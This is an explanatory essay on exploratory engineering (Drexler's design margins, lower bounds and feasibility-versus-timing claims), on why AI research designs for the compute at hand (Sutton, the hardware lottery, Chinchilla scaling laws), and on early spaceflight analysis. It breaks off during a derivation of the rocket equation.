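# Exploratory engineering and engineering practice: designing for imagined resources or for those at hand

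## What exploratory engineering is and how it differs from building things

Exploratory engineering means designing and analysing systems that nobody can yet build, in order to learn what known science allows. An engineer who works this way assumes that some present limit, usually on manufacturing skill or computing power, is gone, and calculates what people could then make within the laws of physics. The American engineer Eric Drexler named the practice in the 1980s, while studying machines with parts the size of molecules. Most engineers and researchers instead look for a working, useful or publishable result that they can reach with the tools, money and time they have now, which is engineering practice in the ordinary sense.

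The two habits can lead to opposite verdicts on the same device. In 1832 Charles Babbage had a working section, about 2,000 parts, of his Difference Engine, a brass-geared calculating machine. Suppose an instrument maker had been asked that year to deliver the complete engine in twelve months. He would have to consider how many gears his workshop could cut accurately enough, what they would cost and how long the customer would keep paying, and he would be sensible to refuse. A mathematician who wanted to know only whether such an engine could work could ignore the workshop and follow the motion through the drawings from gear to gear, looking for a place where it would jam or lose a digit. If she found none, she would conclude that the engine was possible. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book on machines that copy themselves, report that historians reconstructed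 an entire working Difference Engine in 1991 and so proved Babbage's design sound. The mathematician and the instrument maker would both have been right, because the design worked but the complete machine came 159 years after the working section.

### Drexler's account of the method

Drexler wrote about the idea in a 1988 essay, "Exploring Future Technologies". He then wrote his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as his adviser. A technical book, *Nanosystems*, followed in 1992. In Appendix A of the book, Drexler discusses method and uses a more formal name for the idea, theoretical applied science.

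In a 2009 essay, parts of which appear in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, Drexler defines exploratory engineering more briefly as a design process through which people can understand "a subset of the potential capabilities of future levels of technology". It resembles conceptual design, the opening phase of an ordinary project, in which engineers settle the general layout of a machine before detailing the parts. Ordinary engineering design leads to a product, but exploratory engineering, according to LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering*, leads to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce. It covers only a "subset" because plenty of future technology will depend on discoveries that nobody can foresee.

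His example is the rocket. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking techniques or engineering expertise to build large aerospace vehicles. But engineers understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate with reasonable accuracy the strength and weight of a large, well-made aluminium structure. They could therefore reason about rockets that nobody could yet make, and those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

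Drexler distinguishes science from engineering by the intended result, as reported in Futurismic's *Science vs. engineering*. He thinks of an activity as science if people want knowledge, meaning a better model of what exists and how it works, and as engineering if they want a new product, process or design methodology. Exploratory engineering fits this test awkwardly because it produces knowledge using engineers' methods. In *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, Phoenix, writing as director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, places it between the two.

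Exploratory engineering resembles other engineering in that it reasons from what is already known. In a passage on the website Farnam Street, Drexler remarks that scientific inquiry "faces toward the unknown" and that engineering faces the opposite way. A physicist looks for effects that nobody can explain, but an engineer who finds one in a design tries to get rid of it. An exploratory engineer has even more reason to do so, because nobody can test the machine.

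### The contrasts in Appendix A

Drexler sets out several issues that separate theoretical applied science from ordinary engineering. They are easier to follow with one example in mind, here a molecular-scale vacuum pump.

The first heading is "Product manufacturability". A company that sells pumps must be able to make them with machines it owns or can buy, at a price that customers will pay. An exploratory engineer requires only that the pump be a stable arrangement of atoms and that some sequence of physically possible steps lead to it. Drexler addressed the second condition in *Nanosystems*. He devoted one chapter to chemical reactions that a machine brings about by holding molecules in position. In the last chapter, he reasoned backwards from an advanced molecular factory, through smaller and simpler systems, to first-generation machines that would work in solution. He calls this backward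 chaining. According to Freitas and Merkle's report of his 1992 explanation, forward chaining means taking steps that may lead toward the goal and sometimes exploring dead ends.

Product performance is much easier for the explorer, whose pump only has to be good enough to matter, while the company's has to compete with other pumps. Even a pump that works at a hundredth of the best possible speed shows that molecular pumps can exist.

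The explorer is at the greatest disadvantage in direct experimentation. The company can build a prototype, watch it fail, change something and try again, which exposes mistakes that nobody thought to look for. The explorer can use other people's measurements, such as the strength of a chemical bond, but cannot run the pump. In the essay *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994), the computer scientist Nick Szabo is optimistic that computer simulation now lets people demonstrate "with reasonable confidence" that an unbuilt machine would work. Simulation catches errors of geometry and arithmetic, but it helps less when its equations leave out the effect that causes the problem.

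Exploratory engineering depends heavily on accurate models. A company can work with a mediocre model of its pump because it can correct the model through testing, but an explorer has only the model. The explorer can, however, choose what to model, for example by using stiff parts if the behaviour of flexible ones is hard to predict. The accuracy required also depends on the design. An error of thirty per cent may ruin a pump that only just works but make no difference to one with power to spare.

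Exploratory engineering requires a less complete physical specification than manufacturing does. A factory needs the dimensions of every part, the tolerances, and the order of assembly. An exploratory engineer can specify just the size and power of a motor, provided there is good reason to think such motors are possible.

Trouble in engineering often comes from details, so explorers have to justify what Drexler calls "Confidence despite reduced detail". They do so by leaving out only details of a kind that engineers know how to settle in several ways, and by reserving space, mass and power for them. For example, a designer who leaves ample room around a pump doesn't need to choose the bracket that will hold it. This justification fails when the missing detail is the hard part of the problem. Freitas and Merkle admit that in 2004 nobody had a complete design for an assembler, a molecular machine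 that builds other things by putting molecules in place. They thought a coordinated team would need some years to produce one.

### Margins and lower bounds

A design margin is the amount by which a design exceeds its requirements, so that it still works if the calculations are somewhat wrong. Both kinds of engineer use margins, but the sizes they can use are very different.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A strut has to hold 1,000 kilograms. The explorer has never tested the material and accepts that its calculated strength may be wrong by a factor of four, so he designs a strut that should hold 10,000 kilograms. If the true strength is only a quarter of the calculated one, the strut still holds 2,500. A manufacturer has tested many samples to breaking point and knows the strength to within ten per cent, so she designs her strut for 1,500 kilograms. If weight rises in proportion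 to the rated load, the explorer's strut weighs nearly seven times as much as hers. Customers would choose hers, but the explorer has no customers to satisfy. The extra weight is acceptable to him as long as the heavier machine would still do something worth knowing about, and the extra strength makes up for the test he cannot run.

A tenfold margin may not be enough. If five uncertain quantities multiply together and each is wrong by a factor of two in the bad direction, the total error is a factor of 32. A heavier strut also adds load to the parts beneath it, so a margin in one place can use up the margin in another. The explorer therefore has to show that the machine as a whole has a margin. This is harder for a rocket than for a bridge, because a rocket must lift its own structure.

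Because explorers discount their own figures in this way, their results are lower bounds on capability, and more may be possible. Phoenix quotes the aim from Appendix A, "to describe lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". One sound design is enough to show that a thing can exist, but showing that nothing better can exist would require an argument that covered every possible design, including those nobody has thought of. An explorer who searches for a design and fails to find one has therefore learned rather little.

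A few general arguments of the wider sort exist. Drexler's example is the second law of thermodynamics, which lets an engineer dismiss whole classes of device without looking at the drawings, such as engines that turn the warmth of their surroundings into work with no other effect. In his own work he followed a stricter rule, rejecting any proposal without adequate support, including every device that would need a material stronger than any known material or any that accepted physical models describe. This rule surely excludes some devices that would work, so the lower bound is lower than it might have been, but it is also more likely to be true.

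Szabo's aim is broader than Drexler's. He wants theoretical applied science to find out what people can possibly build "and what can't" be built, and he compares it with theoretical computer science. Researchers in that field work out which problems are easy, hard or impossible for a Turing machine, an abstract mathematical model of a computer, and leave others to write the programs. The comparison is helpful for what can be built, but I think most engineers would say it overstates how much they can rule out, since unlike computer scientists they have few impossibility proofs beyond thermodynamics and the conservation laws.

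### What falls outside the method

Szabo limits theoretical applied science to simple designs with conservative margins that draw on mature, well-demonstrated science. He gives two examples of work that does not count. One is designing wormholes, hypothetical tunnels through space and time, because he considers the physical theory behind them too new to support an engineering argument. The other is predicting a dramatic breakthrough in weather forecasting. In the 1960s, and still when Szabo was writing, nobody had a theory with demonstrated power to predict the weather far ahead, so predicting the breakthrough means predicting a scientific discovery.

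The rule is clear at the extremes but less so in between, because physicists may know the laws that govern a system and still be unable to calculate what it will do. Quantum mechanics is long established, yet the exact behaviour of a reaction among many atoms can be very hard to compute from it. Drexler spends early chapters of *Nanosystems* on approximate methods and how accurate they have to be. Szabo writes that nanotechnology needs no new scientific discoveries, and he is right about the fundamental laws. But whether chemists could predict each step well enough to rely on it became part of a long dispute over Drexler's designs.

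### The hidden flaw

A design that nobody can test may contain an unnoticed mistake. Freitas and Merkle raise this objection themselves and concede much of it, writing that some aspect of any preliminary theoretical design will almost certainly turn out to be unworkable. The critic adds that if a single bad part can stop the whole machine, the design is worthless.

Their reply, taken from Drexler, is that engineers usually have more than one way to provide a function. He considers a nanomechanical system with five essential subsystems: a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall. Suppose there are ten plausible designs for each subsystem, and each design has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. The chance that all ten designs for a given subsystem fail is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The chance that all five subsystems have at least one working design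 is then (1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵, or about 0.995. Designs that are each as likely to fail as to work can therefore give near certainty about the whole system. In Appendix A, Drexler describes this as confidence from "uncertainty", because an engineer who cannot say which design will be used may for that reason be confident that one of them will work.

The calculation is correct, but its result is sensitive to its inputs. The first row below is Drexler's case, and the others apply the same formula to different assumptions.

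| Designs per subsystem | Chance that each design works | Chance that all five subsystems are achievable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 51% |
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 12% |
| 10 | 50%, but with a 10% chance per subsystem of a flaw common to all ten | 59% |

The more serious worry is a flaw that all the designs share. Ten designs for a molecular motor may look quite different and still depend on one assumption about how surfaces slide past each other at that scale. If that assumption is wrong, all ten fail, so it is misleading to count them as ten separate chances. Freitas and Merkle argue that the number of possible robotic arms is enormous, and that a proposal to assemble things by positioning molecules would fail for lack of a workable arm only if every one of them proved infeasible. Likewise, they say, if one reaction disappoints, there are other routes to stiff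 hydrocarbons, and other stiff materials after that. These arguments are good answers to a flaw in one arm or one reaction, but they don't help with a problem that affects all arms of molecular size, such as the constant jostling of atoms by heat. Drexler addressed that problem with a whole chapter of *Nanosystems* on how far heat and quantum effects would displace the parts. A shared problem needs that kind of analysis, however many alternative designs there are.

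The alternatives also have to work together and perform well enough. If the best pump fails and a slower one replaces it, the explorer was entitled to claim only the slower pump's performance. Margins and alternative designs therefore depend on each other. The reply is strongest when the claim is modest, so it supports the claim that some molecular positioning device is possible far better than a claim that specifies the device's speed and material.

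Phoenix puts the burden on the critics. He argues that scientists should check the work for specific errors, and that it is unscientific to declare, without naming an error, that molecular manufacturing cannot work. He recalls that Lord Kelvin, a great physicist, was wrong about heavier-than-air flight, though one famous mistake is little evidence of how often doubters are wrong. His demand seems fair to critics who claim impossibility, but not to those who merely withhold belief. Complicated machines often fail on first trial for reasons nobody anticipated, and a reader can take that record into account without finding the fault. Phoenix allows for this, since he recommends that scientists who find no specific error answer "I don't know".

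### Feasibility claims and timing claims

Drexler separates claims that people can build something (feasibility) from claims about when they will (timing). In a passage quoted in *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, Drexler writes that exploratory engineering deals with "the timeless implications of known physical law" and leaves aside "the time-bound consequences of human actions". Szabo makes the same distinction with the words "can" and "will".

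The questions of whether a device is feasible and when it will exist should be kept separate because they need different evidence. Showing that a device is feasible takes physics and a design. Predicting when it will exist requires knowing who will pay for it, what intermediate machines it needs, whether those machines are worth anything in themselves, and what else people might prefer to spend the money on. *Nanosystems* has sixteen chapters, but its contents list includes only one section on development time, near the end. Babbage's plans for the Analytical Engine, a programmable successor to the Difference Engine with a memory of 1,000 fifty-digit numbers, were well specified, yet nobody built it. Freitas and Merkle say that people forgot his proposals and that the stored-program computer came about a century late. They ask whether the limits of workshops or a poor grasp of the theory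 was to blame, which one can't learn from the drawings alone.

Feasibility work can still affect timing. Freitas and Merkle expect that a credible published design would persuade funders to spend more on development, and they argue that people who cannot think systematically about what they are unable to build will take longer to become able to build it. They wrote this in 2004, when they thought molecular manufacturing systems might be possible within two decades, but none appeared in that time. Their argument about funding may still be sound, but it makes feasibility only one of many influences on the date. Freitas and Merkle also warn against confusing a glimpse of the summit with being close to it, and Szabo complains of the "false optimism" of those who hoped for assemblers in the near term.

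Both Szabo and Drexler nevertheless want feasibility results to change how people think about the future. Drexler, writing for the Oxford Martin School, holds that expectations for this century rest on an unspoken assumption that industrial-era technologies will continue to dominate. Szabo goes further and calls projections of more than fifty years that ignore theoretical applied science "at best complete nonsense". By his own distinction, that is too strong, because a projection that leaves out a feasible technology goes wrong only if somebody builds the technology within the period. A feasibility claim does justify treating the technology as a possible development, but its probability has to be estimated in some other way.

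### What ordinary research has to deliver

Szabo begins his essay by recalling that nanotechnologists were often asked why they were just talking about nanotechnology instead of doing it. People who asked this counted even rigorous analysis and computer simulation as talk because, as Szabo puts it, "they aren't hardware and don't pay the bills". He thinks they misjudged the work, but he accepts their standard for proposals to build something. Engineers and investors, he says, rightly scoff at suggestions that they start building enclosed biosphere cities or space colonies now.

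The standard is reasonable given what these people have to produce. A customer wants a thing that works, and a company that puts a tenfold margin into every part will lose that customer to a competitor. Reviewers and funders want a result they can check, preferably an impressive one, within the life of a grant. These demands keep people close to the tools they have. They also help correct mistakes, because a device that does not work embarrasses its maker fairly quickly, while an explorer's mistake may go uncorrected for decades.

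Ordinary work also does not lead by itself to the designs that explorers find. Szabo credits Tim May, a fellow writer on technology, with pointing to the need for a path across the "product desert" between the present and advanced nanotechnology. A company that must sell something at every stage cannot survive a long period with nothing to sell. Szabo responded by writing what he called exploratory business plans, with costs and cash flows for projects that nobody could yet undertake. In one, for gold mining on Mars, he assumed that ores there would match the quality of prehistoric ones on Earth. When people wished him luck in finding investors, he replied that he was not looking for any and wanted to learn which technologies might one day be economic. University science does not need to sell products, but it does not automatically fill the gap either. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate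 Manufacturing Technology* records that those who considered the routes to advanced nanotechnology paid special attention to the difference between curiosity-driven research and large engineering projects with a definite goal.

Drexler writes in Appendix A that, in an ideal world, exploratory engineering would take "only a tiny fraction of the effort" that goes into pure theory, experiment or engineering. Phoenix thinks this is too little, because he sees exploratory engineering as the only rigorous way for the products of science to reach engineers. That view is hard to reconcile with the many devices that came out of prototypes and small improvements. Drexler's proportion seems closer to right. A few people with good calculations can establish that a device is possible, while building it may take thousands of people decades, and they need results to show along the way.

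## Why AI research is fitted to the computers at hand

Artificial intelligence is a good field for studying how present tools shape research, because its main resource constraint, computing power, has loosened so much. An aircraft designer can expect the aluminium of the next decade to be about as strong as today's, whereas AI researchers have long been able to count on much faster computers and could in principle have designed for them. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, argues that most of them instead worked "as if the computation available to the agent were constant".

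### Sutton's four cases

On a fixed computer, one of the few ways to improve a program is to put more human knowledge into it. Sutton grants that this always helps in the short term and that researchers find it satisfying. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler program that uses a bigger computer well outperforms the one with more human knowledge. He names two general methods that can use almost any amount of computation: search, in which a program works through many possibilities, and learning, in which it adjusts itself using data or experience.

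He begins with chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to build in what people understand about the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Disappointed researchers objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did far more computation. Early computer-vision programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features in a picture. Researchers have since turned to neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples.

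Sutton chose cases in which greater computation won, and he does not count the general methods that used plenty of computation and achieved little. His cases also do not show that built-in knowledge is useless. Networks for recognising images still depend on convolution, which looks for the same small pattern everywhere in a picture. This is an assumption about images that people built in, and Sutton lists it among the few notions that survived. His evidence better supports the narrower claim that researchers in these fields put great effort into methods that suited the computers they had but lost their lead when computers improved.

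### A three-year project

Suppose the compute available for training an AI system grows about fivefold a year. A team that designs its method for today's computers will have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as much compute by the end of a three-year project. If the team spends those years adding expert rules to its system, and the rules help as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, a rival with a simple method that improves with compute will match it after about 17 months, well before the project ends.

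At the pace usually associated with Moore's law, a doubling every two years, available computation grows by a factor of only 2.8 in three years, and the same rules keep their lead for more than six and a half years. A doctoral student who wrote chess knowledge into a program in the 1980s could have built a very good program and finished the degree before the advantage disappeared. Sutton partly concedes this when he says that the extra computation arrives "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project".

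Fivefold growth also describes the largest projects better than smaller ones, because their owners buy more chips as well as better ones. A student whose department has the same four processors from year to year has constant compute and is right to plan for it.

### Two graphics cards in 2012

Researchers can also work within a limit they know will soon move. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now known as AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A version of it won that year's ImageNet competition, with the right label missing from its five best guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

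The network's designers wrote that the main limits on its size were the memory on available GPUs and the training time they were willing to tolerate. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip designed for drawing images that is also good at the arithmetic neural networks need. Each of their GPUs had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half of it on each of two GPUs and let the two exchange data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. They also used a simpler formula for the units' output, and in a test on a smaller network it reached the same training error six times faster than the traditional one. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it.

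They expected these limits to ease, and all their experiments suggested that the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". So researchers can fit a design to present machines even when they expect better ones. If the three had waited, they would have had nothing to enter in the competition. They would also have missed things they could learn only by running a network. For example, removing any one of the five convolutional layers made the results worse, although each held no more than 1 per cent of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They probably could not have calculated that beforehand.

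### Papers, demonstrations and budgets

AI researchers design for existing computers because they need results to publish, and they can get results only from programs they can run. David Chapman, who worked in AI in the 1980s, writes in Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* that researchers usually apply a certain kind of program to a certain kind of task and report the percentage it got right. Someone whose method needs a computer a thousand times larger has no percentage to report. Chapman offers this as an insider's impression, without a count of papers. He thinks the field should study computation on "machines we might realistically build in the not-too-distant future", not only on present ones. A proof that a program will eventually find the right answer does not interest him as AI if the program would still be far from it after a trillion years on 10¹⁰⁰ GPUs.

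Impressive demonstrations also count as progress. They attract money, attention and able colleagues faster than technical arguments do, and nobody can demonstrate a program on an imaginary computer. Chapman's Meaningness essay gives the example of SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd that in 1970 seemed to understand typed English. It gave researchers confidence in the AI methods of the day for about fifteen years, but by 1986 Winograd believed that it had only seemed to understand. SHRDLU's performance on a 1970 computer impressed people, but it was poor evidence of whether its methods would keep improving on a larger one.

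Most academics also have very little compute. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed university researchers about the compute they could use for a single project. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Between 70 and 80 per cent used GPUs for jobs such as adapting existing models, running them and training small ones. Only 17 per cent reported pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and their models had under a billion parameters. The organisers found respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and through university Slack channels, so the percentages are rough.

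Participants in a workshop for the American National Science Foundation reached a similar view in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). They expected few researchers to need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, but many to need interactive access to between four and eight. However, what people think they need may partly reflect what they are used to having.

### The hardware lottery

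A doctorate or a research grant lasts a few years, which is too short to wait for a different kind of computer, let alone commission one. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Hardware based on new materials takes ten to twenty years. A chip pays for itself only if people keep using it for more than three years, so chip makers design for programs that already have customers. AI researchers have therefore tended to take hardware as given and work around it, which Hooker considers rational.

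An idea wins the hardware lottery, in Sara Hooker's sense, if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the deep neural network, one with many layers. By the end of the 1980s researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. But the processors of the time were built to carry out complicated instructions one after another, and deep networks need enormous numbers of simple multiplications that can run in parallel. A series of essays had correctly argued in the early 1980s that these networks needed massive parallelism. This was a small example of exploratory engineering, since it identified the kind of machine that a method would need. Attempts to build specialised machines failed for lack of money, shared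 software and a consumer market.

Researchers began to use graphics chips (GPUs) for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Hooker's account complicates Sutton's, which treats computation as a single quantity that grows. But if the chips that become cheap are good at one kind of arithmetic, methods that use that arithmetic will appear to scale and others will not. Hooker points to capsule networks, which their inventors hoped would cope better with rotated objects and the spatial arrangement of parts. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their performance drops sharply on GPUs and similar chips, whose designers concentrated on multiplying matrices. Capsule networks might have disappointed on any chip, and Hooker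 admits that such counterfactuals are hard to establish.

A close fit between methods and chips can also speed progress, according to *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), because it concentrates effort on ideas that people can try immediately, but it can delay ideas that need different hardware. The paper warns that developers may keep refining Transformers, the usual design for language models, and neglect text diffusion, a different way of generating text, because it lacks efficient hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers anticipate new hardware and develop algorithms for it before it is widely available. Such work would be exploratory engineering for hardware a few years away.

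### Compute-optimal training

For language models, researchers have turned the best use of the compute at hand into an exact problem. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its developers can spend a given amount of compute on a larger model or on more text. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the compute C, in FLOP, is roughly

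C ≈ 6ND

because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out the correction.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, start from the situation of a developer who knows in advance how many chips are available and for how long. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so

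C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

An earlier model, Gopher, used almost the same compute as Chinchilla (5.76 × 10²³ FLOP), but it had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher scored 60.0 per cent.

To find the best division, the team trained over 400 models. In one of three methods they fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of several sizes on each. Models that were too small could not absorb enough of what was in the text, and models that were too large used up the budget before they had seen enough of it. The error was lowest somewhere in between. The third method expressed this as a formula,

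L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are penalties for having too few parameters and too little data, and the team fitted A, B, α and β to the results. With C fixed, reducing one penalty increases the other.

All three methods gave nearly the same answer, that the best N and the best D both grow roughly as the square root of C. A developer with 100 times the compute should make the model about ten times as large and train it on about ten times as much text. The three-year project's 125-fold increase in compute would scale Chinchilla to about 780 billion parameters and about 16 trillion tokens of training text.

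These formulas also explain a good deal about academic work. Suppose each of four GPUs performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In a week, they perform about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of that compute is to train a model of about 1.4 billion parameters, not much larger than the models academics in the survey said they were pre-training. Training Chinchilla on the same four GPUs would take about 47 years.

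Hoffmann and colleagues were correcting a rule from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for making models larger. With ten times the compute, developers were to use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Several laboratories then built larger and larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to Kaplan's use of one training schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Most of the models in the earlier work were also small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. Developers had made their largest models too big because of an extrapolation from small ones, and a large run was needed to demonstrate the error.

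The corrected rule of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Developers who expect many people to use a model must also consider the cost of running it. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so these developers have trained them on far more tokens than the rule suggests. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that OLMo-7B's developers used 17.5 times the suggested number of tokens, and that Meta used more than ten times for Llama 3 70B. Running costs are also a present constraint, so these developers were still designing for the resources at hand.

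### Planning beyond the present budget

A formula for the best use of C can also take values of C that nobody can yet afford. Hoffmann and colleagues tabulated the best training runs for models of many sizes, including these:

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Gopher's compute | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.21 × 10²⁰ | 1/4,761 | 20.2 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.76 × 10²³ | 1 | 1.5 trillion |
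| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 221 | 21.2 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 22,516 | 216.2 trillion |

Nobody in 2022 could carry out the training run in the last row. The team calculated it much as an exploratory engineer would, but from patterns fitted to data, which are far less secure than the laws of physics. The team had only two comparable large runs, saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets, and warned of significant uncertainty in extrapolating so far. Still, Chinchilla itself was a successful extrapolation to nearly 200 times the compute of the largest of the nine budgets.

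Planning of this kind depends on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error, or loss, from its size, its data and its training compute. In the simplest, the loss is proportional to training compute raised to a small negative power. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares published estimates and finds that nearly all put this power at about −0.05 if the formula has no term for unavoidable loss. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, whatever the starting amount. Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their laws must fail because the formulas for compute and data contradict each other. That point is far beyond the sizes they had studied, and its exact location depends heavily on the fitted exponents.

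OpenAI relied on a scaling law when it trained GPT-4, because a run of that size was too expensive to tune by trial and error. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted the law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, without looking at partial results, and it proved accurate.

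OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Some abilities were harder to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, performance had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training compute, so nobody outside the company could repeat the predictions.

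The results also favoured those who had bet on scale. Hooker wrote in 2020 that it was unclear whether the race to larger models was sustainable. GPT-3, from that year, scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent three years later.

The people who train the largest models plan beyond what they have tested, but most plan much less far beyond what they can buy. OpenAI's researchers extrapolated across four orders of magnitude, but the run they extrapolated to was already under way on computers they had. They were predicting how a known method would perform, which is a smaller question than what could be built with a trillion times the compute.

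### Small experiments and large ones

Researchers at an AI company must divide a limited supply of compute among many ideas. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews, held in March 2024, with five current or former researchers at leading companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Most still expected the time needed to run experiments to be the main obstacle. One said colleagues already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

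Small experiments have been described as standard practice in AI research. A small experiment mainly takes people's time to code, whereas a large one also uses a great deal of compute, so researchers remove most of the bugs at small scale. An example with invented numbers shows why companies start small and work upwards. Suppose a company tries 100 ideas at a ten-thousandth of full scale, the best ten at a hundredth, and the winner at full scale. The two rounds of tests add only 11 per cent to the cost of the final run, but they let the company consider 100 ideas where it could otherwise have afforded one.

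Small tests can mislead. Some changes that help a small model don't help a large one, or harm it, so developers retest promising ideas at sizes closer to the model they mean to build. Other ideas fail in small tests but would have worked at full scale. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, a company that tested it only on the smaller models would drop it.

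The five interviewees disagreed widely about how much a company could speed up experimental work by moving experiments to smaller scales wherever possible. One estimated 5 per cent, another 15 to 20 per cent and a third a factor of ten. The interviewers found all of them through their own professional networks, so the answers are not a representative sample of opinion in the field, but they suggest that even insiders had no settled view of how far small experiments can replace large ones.

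An idea that looks bad until the end of a very large run would be especially easy to miss. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative proposal on Gwern.net, describes one. It suggests training models of several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, on small, varied and carefully filtered data, with unusually large adjustments at each step. Such a model would perform poorly for most of its training and then, if the conjecture is right, generalise much better than present models do. Researchers could wrongly reject the idea after small trials, because the effect is supposed to depend on great size. A company would therefore have to commit a large budget based on an argument that relies on comparisons between artificial networks and human brains, which are much weaker support than the established physics behind Drexler's designs.

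Companies have good reason to prefer the next efficiency gain. AlexNet's designers trained a large network on two gaming cards, and Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute as Gopher to train a better model a quarter of its size. Such gains remain useful as computers improve. A method that needs a sixth of the training will still need only a sixth on next year's chips, provided the saving holds at larger scale. Expert knowledge in a chess program, by contrast, made up for search that the computers of the time could not do, and it mattered much less once they could. Sutton calls some of the knowledge-based work "a colossal waste" of researchers' time. This seems too harsh where the programs were useful in the meantime, and it would be wrong about efficiency gains. Practice also supplies the measurements on which any extrapolation depends. Hoffmann and colleagues could extrapolate to a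 model of 10 trillion parameters only because they had trained more than 400 much smaller ones on computers they already had.

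## Spaceflight: two designs that proved right and one that did not

Spaceflight offers a longer test of designing things before the tools to build them exist, because people worked out how to reach orbit more than fifty years before anyone did it. Drexler treats spaceflight as a precedent for his own work on molecular machines. Analyses by Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Arthur C. Clarke held up well. Robert Bussard's starship design also began from sound physics but proved wrong.

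### The rocket equation

Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the small Russian town of Kaluga, wrote *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903) five years before it appeared in print. He first considers balloons and cannons as ways to send instruments above the atmosphere. To lift one kilogram of instruments to 27 kilometres, a balloon about six metres across would need an envelope five times lighter than cigarette paper. A much larger balloon could lift the load, but no balloon can rise out of the air that holds it up. A cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower might fire a shell to 300 kilometres, but during the shot everything inside the shell would weigh 1,001 times as much as usual. A rocket can accelerate far more gently.

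Tsiolkovsky then worked out how fast a rocket could go. Imagine one in empty space, far from any planet. It has mass m and throws a small amount of propellant (fuel and the oxygen to burn it), dm, backwards at the exhaust speed v_e. Momentum has to balance, so the rocket gains a speed dv given by

m dv = v_e dm

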